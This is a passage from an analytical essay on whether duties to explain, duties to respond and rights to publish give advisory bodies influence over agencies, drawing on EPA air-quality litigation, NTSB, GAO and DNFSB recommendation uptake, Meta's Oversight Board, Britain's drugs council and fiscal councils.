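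In 2015 the EPA did name a target, 17 ppm-hours, and derived it partly from the Committee's work. The Committee had said that losing 6% of tree growth would be "unacceptably high", and the draft figures linked that loss to 17 ppm-hours. But the Committee had also complained that the figures overemphasized one study of cottonwoods, which are unusually sensitive to ozone. The EPA dropped the cottonwoods, which raised the exposure linked to a 6% loss to 19 ppm-hours and made 17 appear low enough to avoid it. The agency had used its advisers' technical comment to justify a looser target than they had recommended. The court accepted this because the Committee had given conflicting advice about the study.

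The judges did not accept the EPA's decision to average its target of 17 ppm-hours over three years. Seasons of 12, 14 and 25 ppm-hours average 17, although the third could do serious damage. The Committee had warned that averaging would hide bad years and that the EPA should choose a lower number if it averaged, but the EPA kept 17 without explaining why. It had also failed to set any level to protect leaves from visible damage. The court sent both issues back to the EPA.

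In 2020 the EPA reviewed its 2015 ozone limits and kept them, according to Jenner & Block's *NAAQS* (2026). It still had no seasonal limit for plants, even after losing twice in court. The duty had forced the EPA to name a target and tie it to evidence, and the limit had fallen from 0.075 to 0.070 parts per million, but the agency had not accepted the Committee's central recommendation.

### The soot limit since 2020

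The 2020 decision on soot did not test the duty because the Committee's members disagreed about whether to keep the limit at 12, so the EPA had no definite recommendation to reject. The administrator sided with those who wanted to keep the limit, and states and other groups sued. After President Biden took office, the EPA asked the court to pause the case while it reconsidered the decision, and the case has been on hold ever since.

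By the next review the administrator had replaced most of the Committee, and the new members all agreed that 12 was too high. The EPA set the limit at 9, the middle of the range that the majority recommended.

Part of the change came from reading similar evidence differently. Each key study reported the average soot level where it had found harm. In 2020 the administrator took the mean of those averages, 13.5, and noted that the existing limit of 12 was already lower. In 2024 his successor set the limit just below the lowest average, 9.3. Both methods involve a judgement about how cautious to be.

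New evidence also mattered. The studies published after the earlier review included the one with the average of 9.3. Two advisers served in both rounds, and one of them, who had supported keeping 12 the first time, concluded that 12 was inadequate after seeing the newer studies. This is only one person, but it suggests that new members were not the only reason the advice changed.

The EPA then tried to abandon the new limit under President Trump's second administration. It twice told the court that it intended to write a replacement rule, but in November 2025 it instead asked the judges to cancel the 2024 limit, which would have brought back the earlier limit of 12. To restore 12 through a new rule, the EPA would have had to explain why it was rejecting the Committee's unanimous advice. A court order would have spared it that explanation, whether or not officials had this in mind. Asking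 a court to strike down its own rule is therefore one way for an agency to avoid having to explain why it rejected its advisers' advice.

On 26 June 2026, in *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Environmental Protection Agency*, three D.C. Circuit judges unanimously refused the EPA's request and upheld the limit of 9. The agency had argued that its earlier leaders lacked the authority to revise the limit without a full review and should have considered costs. The court held that the EPA may revise a limit early without a full review, and that the Act forbids it to consider costs when setting one. The judges also found that the EPA had adequately explained why it had changed its mind since 2020, and they listed the Committee's unanimous advice among the agency's reasons.

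The advice had therefore helped to defend the rule in court after the EPA's leaders turned against it. Most of the opinion is about the EPA's legal powers, so the advice was not the main reason they lost. But a well-explained decision that follows expert advice is difficult for a later administration to disown without redoing the work. The same ruling could also help an administrator who wants to loosen a limit. The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *PM2.5 NAAQS Quick Take* (2026) notes that the ruling confirms the EPA can act quickly when new science emerges, and the agency may not always use that power to make limits stricter.

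Despite the win in court, the limit can't be put into practice until the EPA identifies the areas where the air is too dirty, which it had been slow to do. In July 2026 a federal court in California ordered the EPA to finish by 6 February 2027, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Court Orders EPA to Implement National Soot Standard* (2026).

### Removing the advisers

The administrator appoints the members of both bodies and can dismiss them. In 2017 the EPA removed some of the Board's members and later replaced them. That October the administrator, Scott Pruitt, barred scientists with EPA grants from the agency's advisory committees. Federal courts rejected that policy in 2020. In 2018 Pruitt's successor disbanded the panel of soot specialists who had been helping the Committee. The specialists met on their own the next year.

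In 2021 the Biden administration dismissed every member of both bodies and appointed new ones. On 28 January 2025, eight days after President Trump returned to office, members learned by email that the EPA was "resetting" both bodies, Michigan Public (2025) reported. The EPA later said it wanted to reverse the bodies' "politicization" under President Biden. The environmental law group Earthjustice called the dismissals an attack on the agency's integrity.

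Both bodies stayed empty for more than a year. The EPA named a new Committee in March 2026, which held its first public meeting on 22 July, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists. Reilly and Guillén (2026) reported in *Zeldin skips over academics for influential EPA advisory panel* that the members include industry representatives but no academic researchers, who usually make up most of the group. The EPA stressed that it had appointed two members from state air agencies.

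The Board returned in April 2026 with 37 members, 21 of them from universities and five from industry, according to Bloomberg Tax's *EPA Chief Zeldin Names New Members of Science Advisory Board* (2026). Guillén (2026) reported in *Zeldin rebuilds Science Advisory Board* that the members include a prominent critic of mainstream climate science and two employees of the chemical company Chemours.

A duty to explain may make these purges more tempting. If the law requires an agency to consult its advisers and rejecting their advice is difficult, the easiest option is to choose advisers who will recommend what it already wants. Mondaq's *EPA Again Reconstitutes the SAB and CASAC*, a post by a lawyer who follows these cases, suggests that the weight courts give to the Committee may be why administrations want to control its membership. The duty can't be the whole explanation, because administrations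 have purged the Board just as thoroughly, and the EPA has no duty to answer the Board.

An administrator can probably make opposition less likely by choosing the Board's members, but can't rule it out. Trump appointees made up most of the Board that criticised the four proposals in 2019.

Because the Committee has only seven members, each appointment matters more. Those members cannot cover everything from lung disease to tree growth, so for decades the Committee worked with larger panels of specialists on each pollutant. In its *CASAC July 22 Meeting Comments* (2026), the Environmental Protection Network urged the new Committee to make such panels its highest priority for every review.

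### How much did the duty to explain add?

The same lawyer has called agreement with the Committee "both a necessary and sufficient condition" for surviving in court. The two ozone cases show that agreement isn't necessary, because the EPA's primary limits survived both times even though the agency had rejected part of the Committee's advice. Agreement is closer to being sufficient. In 2013, the court rejected industry's argument that the new ozone limit was too strict, partly because every member of the Committee's panel had wanted the old one lowered.

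Under this duty, the EPA gains a strong defence against whichever side is unhappy if it follows the Committee's advice. If it departs from the advice, it must write a better explanation, and a court might make it write another. An official who mainly wants the rule to survive therefore has a good reason to draft it to fit the advice they expect. This could be the duty's largest effect, but we can't detect it from a list of court cases.

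Comparing the Committee with the Board probably overstates what the duty adds, because the two handle different questions. The Committee recommends a number for a limit that the EPA must review every five years. The EPA must by law base that limit on health alone, so it can't reject the advice as too expensive. The Board comments on almost anything the agency does, including rules for which Congress wants costs considered. Officials can accept everything the Board says about the science and still have a lawful reason to do something else.

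The Committee also benefits because well-organised states, companies and health groups challenge nearly every new air limit in court, so somebody is usually ready to tell a judge that the EPA ignored its advisers. Without a lawsuit, the EPA would still have to explain why it departed from their advice, but no court would review the explanation.

Finally, the duty to explain has little effect when the EPA fails to act, because it applies only when the agency proposes or issues a rule. The EPA's next review of the ozone limits was due in 2025. As of April 2026 it had not published even a plan for the review, Jenner & Block reported, and nobody had sued to make it start.

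## Does a duty to respond make agencies adopt more recommendations?

The Clean Air Act requires the EPA to explain its decisions to one committee about one type of rule. Congress has given several standing oversight bodies a broader right to a response. These bodies investigate agencies year after year without waiting to be consulted, and agencies must answer their recommendations but don't have to act on them.

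Some of these overseers report that agencies adopt around four-fifths of their recommendations, but these rates depend heavily on how each overseer counts. Agencies might also have adopted much of the advice without a duty to reply. No published study seems to have compared adoption rates before and after a government introduced such a duty.

### Who must answer, and by when

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates every civil aviation accident in the country and major accidents on railways, roads, waterways and pipelines. It tells recipients in *Responding to our Safety Recommendations*, "We can only make recommendations". Many recommendations go to the Transportation Department, which contains the regulators for aviation, rail and road safety. The U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation § 1135* gives the Transportation Secretary 90 days to send a formal written response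 stating whether the department intends to adopt all, part or none of the recommendation. The response must include a timetable for anything the department intends to adopt and reasons for anything it refuses. The NTSB must put the recommendation and the response in a free public database. The department's *DOT Order 2000.2* (2026) shortens the deadline to 30 days for urgent recommendations.

GAO, Congress's auditor, has a looser arrangement. The U.S. Code gives the head of an agency 180 days to tell GAO and several congressional committees what the agency has done or plans to do about a recommendation. With its next budget request, the agency must also send a statement to the committees that control its money.

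Congress wrote the most detailed procedure for the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB), a five-member body that advises the Energy Secretary on safety at the sites where the United States makes nuclear weapons and stores the waste. The Energy Department both owns these sites and regulates their safety. The procedure has four steps:

1. The DNFSB sends the Secretary a draft at least 30 days before it issues a recommendation, under the U.S. Code's *Board recommendations* (2023).
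2. After the DNFSB publishes the final version, the Secretary has 45 days to accept or reject it, in whole or in part.
3. The Secretary then has 90 days to submit a plan for carrying out whatever he or she accepted.
4. The department must complete the plan within a year, or tell Congress why it is late and when it will finish.

The DNFSB can't fine the department or write rules for it. According to GAO, Congress created the procedure so that the department could not easily disregard its advice.

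In Britain, select committees of members of Parliament scrutinise each government department. The government has committed to answering their reports within two months, but this is a convention, not a statute. *Selective Influence* (2011), by Meg Russell and Meghan Benton of University College London, is the best-known count of what happens to the committees' recommendations. It covers seven committees from 1997 to 2010.

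| Overseer | Who must reply | Deadline | Latest uptake figure | When a recommendation counts as adopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTSB | US Transportation Secretary | 90 days | 27 of the 33 to the department that the NTSB closed in 2025 (82%) | The NTSB finds the agency's action acceptable |
| GAO | Head of the agency | 180 days | 77% of those from fiscal year 2020, by September 2025 | GAO verifies that the agency has done all of it |
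| DNFSB | US Energy Secretary | 45 days, then 90 for a plan | 3 of 4 from 2019–2023 accepted, 1 completed | The Secretary accepts it, and later the DNFSB closes it |
| UK select committees | The government | Two months, by convention | About 40%, 1997–2010 | The government's reply accepts it, in the researchers' judgement |

The last column of this table describes four different events, some much easier to achieve than others, so the table does not show that GAO is about twice as persuasive as a select committee.

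### What counts as adopted

The NTSB closes a recommendation when it is satisfied with the result or has given up. Its *Annual Report to Congress 2025* lists 27 recommendations to the Transportation Department closed as acceptable that year and 6 closed as unacceptable, which gives the 82% in the table. But another 186 were still open at the end of the year although the NTSB had judged the department's response unacceptable. If we count those as failures too, uptake falls to 12%.

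The 12% figure understates how often agencies adopt recommendations, because it compares one year's successes with a backlog that took many years to build up. The 82% overstates it, because the NTSB decides when to give up. While it keeps pressing a reluctant agency, the recommendation stays open and doesn't lower the rate.

| Regulator, 2025 | Closed, acceptable | Closed, unacceptable | Still open, response unacceptable |
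|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Aviation Administration | 9 | 6 | 60 |
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration | 5 | 0 | 62 |
| Federal Railroad Administration | 5 | 0 | 38 |

On the closed-case measure, the highway and rail regulators score 100% and the aviation regulator scores 60%. But the highway regulator has about as many unacceptable responses outstanding as the aviation regulator, and has fixed fewer problems. A journalism centre that used a different count found that the rail regulator had acted on only 5 of 81 NTSB recommendations (6%), according to *Investigative report examines FRA inaction on safety recommendations* (2026).

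GAO uses a fixed period instead, which stops old disputes from dropping out of the count. It also gives no credit for partial implementation, and its staff must check that the agency has done what it reports. By this fairly strict test, agencies had implemented 77% of the relevant recommendations by the end of fiscal year 2025, up from 70% a year earlier, according to GAO's *Performance and Accountability Report Fiscal Year 2025*.

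The rise from 70% to 77% comes from tracking the same recommendations for an extra year. Until 2024 GAO checked recommendations four years after making them, and in 2025 it switched to five, explaining that agencies often keep working on its advice into the fifth year. Agencies had implemented 70% of fiscal year 2020's recommendations after four years and 77% after five. Based on past experience, GAO had expected the extra year to add about four points, so seven is a good result, but the two figures don't measure whether agencies treat newer advice any better.

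Even five years can be too short to tell whether an agency will adopt a recommendation. In 2016 GAO reported that people with student loans, especially on the west coast, had trouble reaching the call centres that handled their debts, and it recommended minimum opening hours. The Education Department set them in October 2024. Under either rule, that recommendation would have counted as a failure in the official rate.

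GAO also measures uptake in more than one way. In its long-running work on overlapping federal programmes, agencies and Congress had fully addressed 72% of 2,148 items by March 2026 and partly addressed about another 5%, according to GAO's *Fiscal Year 2027 Performance Plan*. GAO combines these into a rate of 77%. Its headline rate for agencies is also 77%, but that rate excludes partial work, and the rate for overlapping programmes has no fixed time limit.

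Russell and Benton's 40% comes from the government's written replies, so it measures roughly what the government promised to do. They also found that the government later implemented a similar share of recommendations, though not necessarily the same ones, since a government can accept advice and never act on it, or reject advice and adopt it later.

### Accepted but not carried out

An agency can accept a recommendation without fully carrying it out. The Energy Secretary accepted three of the nuclear board's four recommendations from 2019 to 2023, but only one of those three is complete.

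That recommendation concerned accidents that could occur at the Pantex plant in Texas, where workers assemble and dismantle nuclear weapons. ExchangeMonitor's *DNFSB Demands DOE Formally Accept or Reject Pantex Safety Recommendations* (2019) reported that the DNFSB had to press the department for a formal decision in September 2019. The department then accepted the recommendation, carried out its plan and reviewed whether the changes had worked. The DNFSB closed the case in January 2025, according to the Department of Energy (2026). The procedure worked roughly as Congress intended, although it took more than five years.

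A 2020 recommendation called for the Department of Energy to strengthen its general rules on nuclear safety. In the department's letter, the Secretary accepted the recommendation but added that the department "cannot commit to a specific outcome in a future rulemaking". This wording is reasonable because an agency is supposed to hear from the public before it decides what a rule will contain. But it also means that the department could accept the recommendation, study the matter and leave the rules unchanged. By the autumn of 2024, the department had completed 11 of the 17 milestones in its plan. It then reported delays to three of the remaining six.

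In July 2026 the DNFSB (2026) told Congress that the department had met none of the commitments in its implementation plans that were due or overdue in the first half of the year. The department had also explicitly refused eight requests for access to information or meetings, including a regular call on which managers of weapons sites share safety lessons. Officials said some of the material was internal or preliminary and some was outside the board's remit. The department had cooperated more in fiscal year 2025, when it gave the DNFSB more than 3,000 documents in response to 181 requests and completed 13 of the reports the board had asked for.

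The DNFSB says that the department cooperated fully for most of the previous three decades, and the basic duty to answer recommendations was in force throughout. If that is right, the duty can't explain why 2026 was different after years of cooperation, and the cause was probably a change in the department's willingness to comply. When the department stops answering, the board can report this to Congress but can't itself make the Secretary reply.

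The fourth recommendation, which the Secretary rejected, was about safety at facilities in South Carolina that handle tritium, a radioactive gas used in nuclear weapons. In 2023, after the rejection, the DNFSB asked for yearly reports on the department's own efforts to make the facilities safer, but the report due in April 2026 never came. A table of acceptances would count this only as a rejection, even if those efforts eventually fixed much of the problem.

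### Easier requests

Overseers can raise the share of their recommendations that agencies adopt by making easier ones. Suppose an agency adopts 90% of easy recommendations, such as updating a manual, and 40% of hard ones, such as redesigning an inspection programme. If a larger share of the overseer's recommendations are easy the next year, the overall adoption rate rises even though the agency adopts each kind at the same rate as before.

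| Invented figures | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Easy recommendations made | 40 | 80 |
| Easy recommendations adopted (90%) | 36 | 72 |
| Hard recommendations made | 60 | 20 |
| Hard recommendations adopted (40%) | 24 | 8 |
| Total adopted out of 100 | 60 | 80 |

The share of recommendations adopted rises from 60% to 80%, although the agency is no more willing to take advice. It also carries out only a third as many hard reforms, so the public may well be worse off in the year with the higher adoption rate.

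Russell and Benton found that the government was more likely to adopt recommendations for small changes, while about a third of those calling for significant changes succeeded. That is still a respectable rate for committees that can't compel anything. But a committee that cared mainly about its success rate would have good reason to avoid ambitious proposals.

GAO aims to have 80% of its recommendations implemented and instructs its staff to make them specific, feasible and cost-effective. That is sensible advice, but the target could gradually change what staff consider feasible. GAO partly guards against this by picking out priority recommendations and writing to the heads of agencies about them. In one such letter, posted on the website NASA Watch, GAO told NASA that it had implemented 72% of the recommendations from five years earlier but no priority ones since August 2025. NASA had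 only four priority recommendations open in July 2026, so we can't conclude much from one year, but the overall rate doesn't show whether an agency is dealing with what the auditor considers most important.

The size of a request also seems to have mattered after an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people. That March the NTSB made urgent recommendations about the local airspace, and it reports that the Transportation Secretary acted on them immediately. Its final report in January 2026 contained 50 recommendations. Six months later the NTSB's chair said the country was no closer to fixing many of the safety gaps behind the accident, and Congress had not finished a bill dealing with them. The early requests were narrower, but they also came while the crash was still in the news, so it's hard to tell whether their scope or their timing explains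 the faster response.

Differences between requests also make it hard to test the duty by comparing recipients it covers with those it does not. The law that requires the Transportation Secretary to reply to NTSB recommendations does not apply to the companies, trade associations and state governments that receive them. In 2025, the NTSB closed 82 recommendations to recipients outside the department other than the Coast Guard, and 77 of those (94%) ended acceptably, compared with 82% for the department. But the NTSB may ask a railway to retrain its crews and a regulator to write a national rule, and a national rule takes far longer and attracts more opposition. The figures therefore show neither that the duty works nor that it is useless.

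### Changes that were already under way

An agency may also adopt a recommendation because it had already planned the change. Auditors usually spend months talking to officials before they publish, and a reform that an official mentions in an early meeting may end up among the recommendations. When the agency implements it, the auditor records a success in good faith.

GAO applies a stricter test when it counts the benefits of its work, such as a safer service, than when it calculates its uptake rate. To claim a benefit, its staff must document a cause-and-effect link between the work and the change. The uptake rate only measures whether agencies did what GAO recommended. GAO recorded 1,295 benefits in fiscal year 2025, apart from financial savings. These are better evidence of influence, though GAO is judging its own work and the total doesn't show what share of its advice made a difference.

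An overseer can also have influence that its uptake rate leaves out. The NTSB keeps a separate list of "safety actions", which are improvements that companies or agencies make because of an investigation. Investigators found, for example, that a fishing boat had capsized in Alaska after hitting a rock that was not on the chart. They reported the rock through the mapping agency's ordinary feedback system, and the agency added it to the chart. The NTSB recorded 356 safety actions in 2025, none of which count towards its uptake rate. An overseer that resolves problems informally could therefore have more influence than its formal record suggests. It could also have a lower uptake rate, because only the disputed matters would become recommendations.

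### Binding rulings and advice at Meta

Meta's Oversight Board issues both binding rulings and non-binding recommendations, so the two can be compared within one body, although it oversees a company and not a government agency. Meta set it up to review decisions about what people may post on its platforms. Meta has agreed to obey the board's rulings on individual posts and accounts unless doing so would break the law. The board may also recommend changes to Meta's policies, but Meta only has to reply to these publicly within 60 days.

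In 2021, Facebook's Oversight Board upheld the company's suspension of Donald Trump but ruled that it could not be indefinite. Facebook had to act on that ruling, and it changed the suspension to two years. The board also made 19 policy recommendations, which Facebook was free to accept or reject. Facebook said it would fully implement 15, implement one in part, keep studying two and take no further action on one.

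Meta would probably carry out more rulings than recommendations even if both were voluntary, because a ruling usually takes little work. Meta may only have to restore one post, whereas a recommendation to notify every user whose post it removes, in dozens of languages, could take engineers months. Any gap between Meta's compliance with rulings and its adoption of recommendations therefore doesn't measure the effect of binding power alone.

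The comparison also can't show what the duty to reply adds, because Meta must reply to every recommendation. In its replies, Meta can classify a recommendation as work it already does, and the board separately records whether Meta has published enough information to show that it implemented the advice. If government overseers made the same distinctions, their uptake rates would be lower but easier to interpret.

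### The missing before-and-after study

One way to test whether a duty to respond makes agencies adopt more recommendations is to compare adoption before and after a legislature imposes one. Three changes in American law nearly allow this comparison, but in each case something else changed at about the same time.

A law of January 1975 first required the Transportation Secretary to respond to the NTSB's recommendations, almost eight years after the NTSB was created. It would be hard to isolate the effect of this duty by comparing recommendations from before and after, because the same law took the NTSB out of the Transportation Department and made it fully independent. Independence might have changed both how bold the NTSB's recommendations were and how seriously officials took them.

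In August 2010 Congress began requiring the Secretary of Transportation to report yearly on the NTSB's recommendations about airlines and to explain any missed deadlines. The department completed more NTSB recommendations in 2010 than in any of the previous few years, according to the Department of Transportation's *U.S. Transportation Secretary Ray LaHood Announces More NTSB Recommendations Completed in 2010* (2012). The new requirement can explain little of that increase, because it began more than halfway through the year and most recommendations take years to complete. The 90-day deadline for replies was also the same in the earlier years. LaHood had made safety his stated priority, and a determined Secretary seems the likelier cause.

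The third change weakened a duty. In January 2019 Congress gave agencies 180 days to answer GAO instead of 60, as the U.S. Code's amendment notes record. If quick replies lead to action, uptake should have fallen for recommendations made after that date. On GAO's old four-year measure, it did:

| Fiscal year of the recommendations | Deadline for the reply | Implemented within four years |
|---|---|---|
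| 2016 | 60 days | 77% |
| 2017 | 60 days | 76% |
| 2018 | 60 days | 77% |
| 2019 | Changed in January 2019 | 75% |
| 2020 | 180 days | 70% |

I hesitate to blame the longer deadline. The pandemic began halfway through fiscal year 2020 and disrupted almost every agency for much of the time it was supposed to be acting on the advice. The same law also strengthened accountability by requiring agencies to report on their open recommendations with their annual budget requests to Congress. An extra four months to write a letter seems unlikely to stop an agency from finishing a reform within four years. There is also only one full year of data after the change, because GAO then switched to its five-year measure.

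A better study would introduce the duty in stages. A government could choose ten of twenty agencies by lot and require them to answer their auditor this year, then extend the duty to the other ten three years later. Researchers could compare the two groups in between. Auditors might make different recommendations once they knew that agencies had to answer, so someone who didn't know which agencies had the duty would need to rate how difficult each recommendation was.

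### What the duty produces

A duty to respond does produce a record. The Transportation Department must respond to NTSB recommendations and the NTSB grades its responses, so we know that it has given 186 unacceptable ones. Without the duty, the department would have left many of those recommendations unanswered, and outsiders could not tell whether it had refused them or never read them. The record also lets outsiders check whether agencies did what they promised, as with the six-year-old nuclear safety recommendation that the Energy Department accepted but has not finished carrying out.

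The duty to respond sets a deadline, so an overseer can complain about a specific missed date. The DNFSB's July 2026 letter was effective as a public complaint because it could list what the Energy Department owed and when each item had been due. But a deadline for replying does not limit how long the work can take. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendations* says that closing a recommendation usually takes several years. Of these laws, only the one covering the Energy Department sets a time limit for the work itself, and it allows the department to report a delay instead of finishing within the year.

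A duty to respond also identifies who made the decision. The Energy Secretary must personally accept or reject the nuclear board's advice, so a later accident could be traced to a signed refusal. An official who expects to sign the response may read the recommendation more carefully. This effect is plausible and could be the main way the duty changes decisions, but it cannot be confirmed from any of the uptake figures.

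A duty to respond does not guarantee an informative response. GAO's *Audit Recommendations* found that when agencies reported on their open recommendations for their 2024 budget requests, some gave details, while others wrote only "open" or "in progress", or told readers to ask GAO. The law on NTSB recommendations is better in this respect, because it requires the Department of Transportation to say whether it will adopt a recommendation fully, partly or not at all, and to give reasons for refusing. But nobody is as well placed to test those reasons as the court that reviews the EPA's air pollution limits is to test the EPA's.

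The duty to respond also does not ensure that the overseer can keep issuing recommendations. The DNFSB lost its quorum of three in January 2025, when its chair retired and left two members, according to the DNFSB Office of the Inspector General (2025). Nuclear News' *DNFSB's Summers ends board tenure, extending agency's loss of quorum* (2025) reported that only one of the board's five seats has been filled since October 2025. GAO had warned that the board would be unable to issue recommendations with only one member. The Energy Secretary is still legally required to answer every new recommendation within 45 days, but there will be no new recommendations until the President and the Senate fill the empty seats.

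## What does a right to publish add?

A right to publish lets an advisory body that cannot force an agency to act inform others who might, such as a legislature, a court, a lender or a newspaper. In 2026, the US nuclear safety board could not make the Energy Secretary reply, but it could complain to Congress in a public letter.

Publication has worked best on government budgets, where independent watchdogs probably make official forecasts more accurate. It did little for two groups of scientific advisers in Britain and the United States. They had the facts and spoke up in time, but found nobody willing and able to overrule the government.

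### How publicity raises the cost of an override

Under the override rule, an agency rejects advice when its gain, *G*, exceeds the cost, *C*. Publicity can raise *C*. Let *H* be the harm an audience could do to the agency, for example by cutting its budget or striking down its decision. Let *q* be the chance that the audience learns of the problem and acts. The expected cost is then

*C* = *q* × *H*

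Suppose *H* is 20 and Congress has a 10% chance of acting if the overseer warns the agency only in private, so *C* is 2. If a published report raises that chance to 50%, *C* rises to 10. An agency that gains 6 from its preferred decision would ignore the private warning but not the public one.

For publication to make this much difference, four conditions have to hold:

- Access to the facts. An overseer that knows only what the agency has already announced can't add much to *q*.
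- Freedom from clearance. If the agency can edit or block a report, or dismiss its author, it will be most tempted to do so when the report would hurt most.
- Publication before the decision is final. Changing a draft is usually easier than reversing a decision, although a late report may still help a court or affect the next decision.
- An audience with power. If no reader can harm the agency, *H* is close to zero, however good the report is.

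The formula leaves out persuasion, since officials may simply read the report and agree with it. But they could do that without publication.

### David Nutt and the British drugs council

Britain's Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs advises ministers on how strictly the law should treat each drug. In early 2009 the Home Secretary, Jacqui Smith, moved cannabis into a stricter class against the council's advice. According to WSWS's *Britain* (2009), she also warned the council's chair, David Nutt, not to start a public debate about drug policy.

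That October Nutt said in a lecture that smoking cannabis created only a "relatively small risk" of psychotic illness. Smith's successor, Alan Johnson, dismissed him, writing, "I cannot have public confusion between scientific advice and policy" (quoted in Corbyn, 2009, *Nutt sacked by Home Secretary*). The government's own chief scientific adviser, John Beddington, agreed with Nutt that cannabis was less harmful than alcohol or tobacco.

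The dismissal gave the dispute far more publicity. Two council members promptly resigned, and a House of Commons committee published Johnson's explanation alongside Nutt's (UK Parliament, *Home Secretary responds to MPs on sacking of Professor Nutt*, 2009). Senior scientists drafted principles for the treatment of independent advice. The government then consulted on its own version, which eminent scientists attacked (Dyer, *Scientists protest against proposals on advisory group membership*, 2010).

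Under the final principles, issued in 2010, advisers may discuss their advice in public even when it conflicts with government policy, but neither they nor ministers should undermine mutual trust. Nutt objected in a statement to the Science Media Centre that ministers cannot impose trust "by ministerial decree". His objection has some force, because a minister could still accuse a public critic of breaking that trust. Cannabis remained in the stricter class after the principles were issued.

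In 2023 the UK government overruled the council again, this time without dismissing anyone. The government had asked the council for a new review of nitrous oxide (laughing gas), which BBC's *Nitrous oxide* described as the second most-used drug among 16- to 24-year-olds, and had said it was ready to take "tough action" if the council recommended further restrictions. The council sent its review to the Home Secretary on 6 March, advising against a ban under the main drugs law.

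The government announced a ban later that month. In a letter to the council, the policing minister, Philp (2023), expressed "full confidence" in its scientific advice but cited reports of rising health and social harms and widespread use by children. The Home Secretary, Suella Braverman, said the public was "fed up with crime and nuisance behaviour" (Drink and Drugs News, *Government bans nitrous oxide*).

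The rules on scientific advice seem to have worked as intended. The council published its view, its chair stayed in post, and the UK government answered its other recommendations in writing. But Parliament was the only audience that could readily have stopped the ban, and the government had a majority there. Ministers could also accept everything the council said about health and still ban the drug because of litter and disorder.

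### The soot panel that met without the EPA

The EPA dismissed its panel of 20 soot specialists in October 2018. The panel had been reviewing the evidence since 2016, its chair, Christopher Frey, told NC State University. House Science Committee Democrats' *Letter to Administrator Wheeler Urging EPA to Reinstate the Particulate Matter Panel* (2019) did not bring the panel back. So in October 2019 the specialists met in a hotel near Washington as guests of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group.

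The dismissed scientists had no assurance that the EPA would give their work more weight than any other unsolicited comment, according to Bloomberg Law's *Undeterred, Dismissed Scientists Plod Through Air Quality Reviews*. On 22 October they published a letter telling the EPA's administrator that the existing limits did not protect public health. They wanted the yearly limit for fine particles cut from 12 micrograms per cubic metre to between 8 and 10. Goldman (2019), in *The Experts Have Spoken*, pointed out that the timing was good because the official Committee was meeting that week to discuss the same question.

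The letter had no visible effect on the 2020 decision, which left the limit at 12. The EPA's duty to explain itself covered only the official Committee's advice, not the unofficial panel's. A court might still have asked whether the agency had properly considered the panel's evidence, but the lawsuit stalled before any judge ruled.

In 2024, however, the EPA chose a limit of 9, within the range the panel had proposed. Frey had joined the agency's research office in 2021. The evidence, the official advisers and the administration had all changed since the panel's 2019 letter, so the letter deserves only part of the credit. It probably helped to keep the case for a stricter limit in public view until officials who agreed with it took over.

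### Budget watchdogs

Independent fiscal councils check whether a government's budget plans and forecasts are realistic. Most can publish their views but can't change the budget. The International Monetary Fund's database covers 54 councils operating at the end of 2024 (Alonso, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025, *Fiscal Council Dataset*). Beetsma and Debrun use a mathematical model in *Fiscal Councils* to show that a council with no direct control over policy can still restrain deficits if it helps voters judge how well the government manages money.

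Beetsma, Debrun and colleagues (2018), in *Independent Fiscal Councils*, tested whether councils improve forecasts and compliance with budget rules in 27 European Union countries. They define a forecast error as the figure the government forecast a year ahead minus the estimate made a year afterwards. A positive error means that the government was too optimistic. They then estimate

error = country effect + year effect + *α* × strength of budget rules + *β* × council + other factors

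where "council" is 1 if the country had one the year before and 0 if it did not. The country effect removes lasting differences between, say, Germany and Greece, and the year effect removes shocks that hit everyone, such as a global recession. The coefficient *β* is the difference associated with having a council. The table gives *β* for their main forecast results and for a similar equation on compliance.

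| Outcome | Difference with a council | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Optimism about economic growth | −0.34 points | 0.29 |
| Optimism about the budget balance | −0.74% of GDP | 0.53 |
| Size of errors about growth, in either direction | +0.25 points | 0.43 |
| Size of errors about the budget balance, in either direction | −1.13% of GDP | 0.60 |
| Compliance with spending and budget-balance rules | +1.06% of GDP | 0.55 |

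The budget balance here excludes interest payments, and compliance is the gap between a rule's limit and the actual result. The estimated effects on budget errors and compliance are large. A fall of 1.13% of GDP would remove about two-thirds of the average budget error. But researchers usually treat an estimate as clearly different from zero only if it is at least about twice its standard error, and none of the five quite reaches that. Some other versions of the compliance test did meet that standard. Councils did not seem to improve compliance with debt limits.

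Beetsma and colleagues suggest that councils affect budget forecasts more than growth forecasts because banks and international bodies already publish growth forecasts, while the government has little competition in forecasting its own budget. In the formula, *q* was already high for growth, so another published forecast added little.

A government that wants to be careful with money may both create a council and forecast honestly, in which case the council deserves less credit. Metz, Ulloa-Suárez and Valencia (2026), in *Does oversight pay off?*, tried to estimate the effect of the councils themselves by using differences in when countries created them. They studied 55 European and Latin American countries from 1998 to 2019 and found that forecast errors shrank within two years of a council's creation for growth, and after four to five years for revenue and spending. We would expect slow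 improvement if councils work by building a reputation, but a government's wider reforms could also take that long.

The evidence that councils change the budget itself is weaker. Marcano, Sánchez and Puente (2024), in *¿Los consejos fiscales inciden en la gestión de las finanzas públicas nacionales?*, matched each country that had a council with a "synthetic" twin, a weighted mix of countries without councils whose finances had followed almost the same path before the council existed. They compared the pairs over the following years.

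All nine of their main estimates pointed towards healthier finances, but only one was statistically significant. That was an improvement of 1.9% of GDP in the budget balance before interest, and it lost significance once they adjusted for other factors. Their first estimate for debt was a fall of 4.2% of GDP with a standard error of 7.8, so the true effect could be a large fall or a moderate rise. The study included only 13 to 15 countries with councils, so it could easily have missed a useful effect.

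*An evaluation of IFIs impact on EU countries budget deficits*, by Capraru, Georgescu and Sprincean, found that EU countries with fiscal watchdogs ran smaller deficits between 2000 and 2019. Romania's fiscal council published the paper, so the council had an interest in the answer.

None of these studies isolates the effect of publishing. Nearly all councils issue public reports, so researchers can't compare those that publish with those that don't. Some governments must also explain why they departed from a council's view, and a few must use its forecasts. Beetsma and colleagues could not identify which features of a council mattered most. They warn that pressure to meet budget rules could encourage creative accounting, which would not show up in their data.

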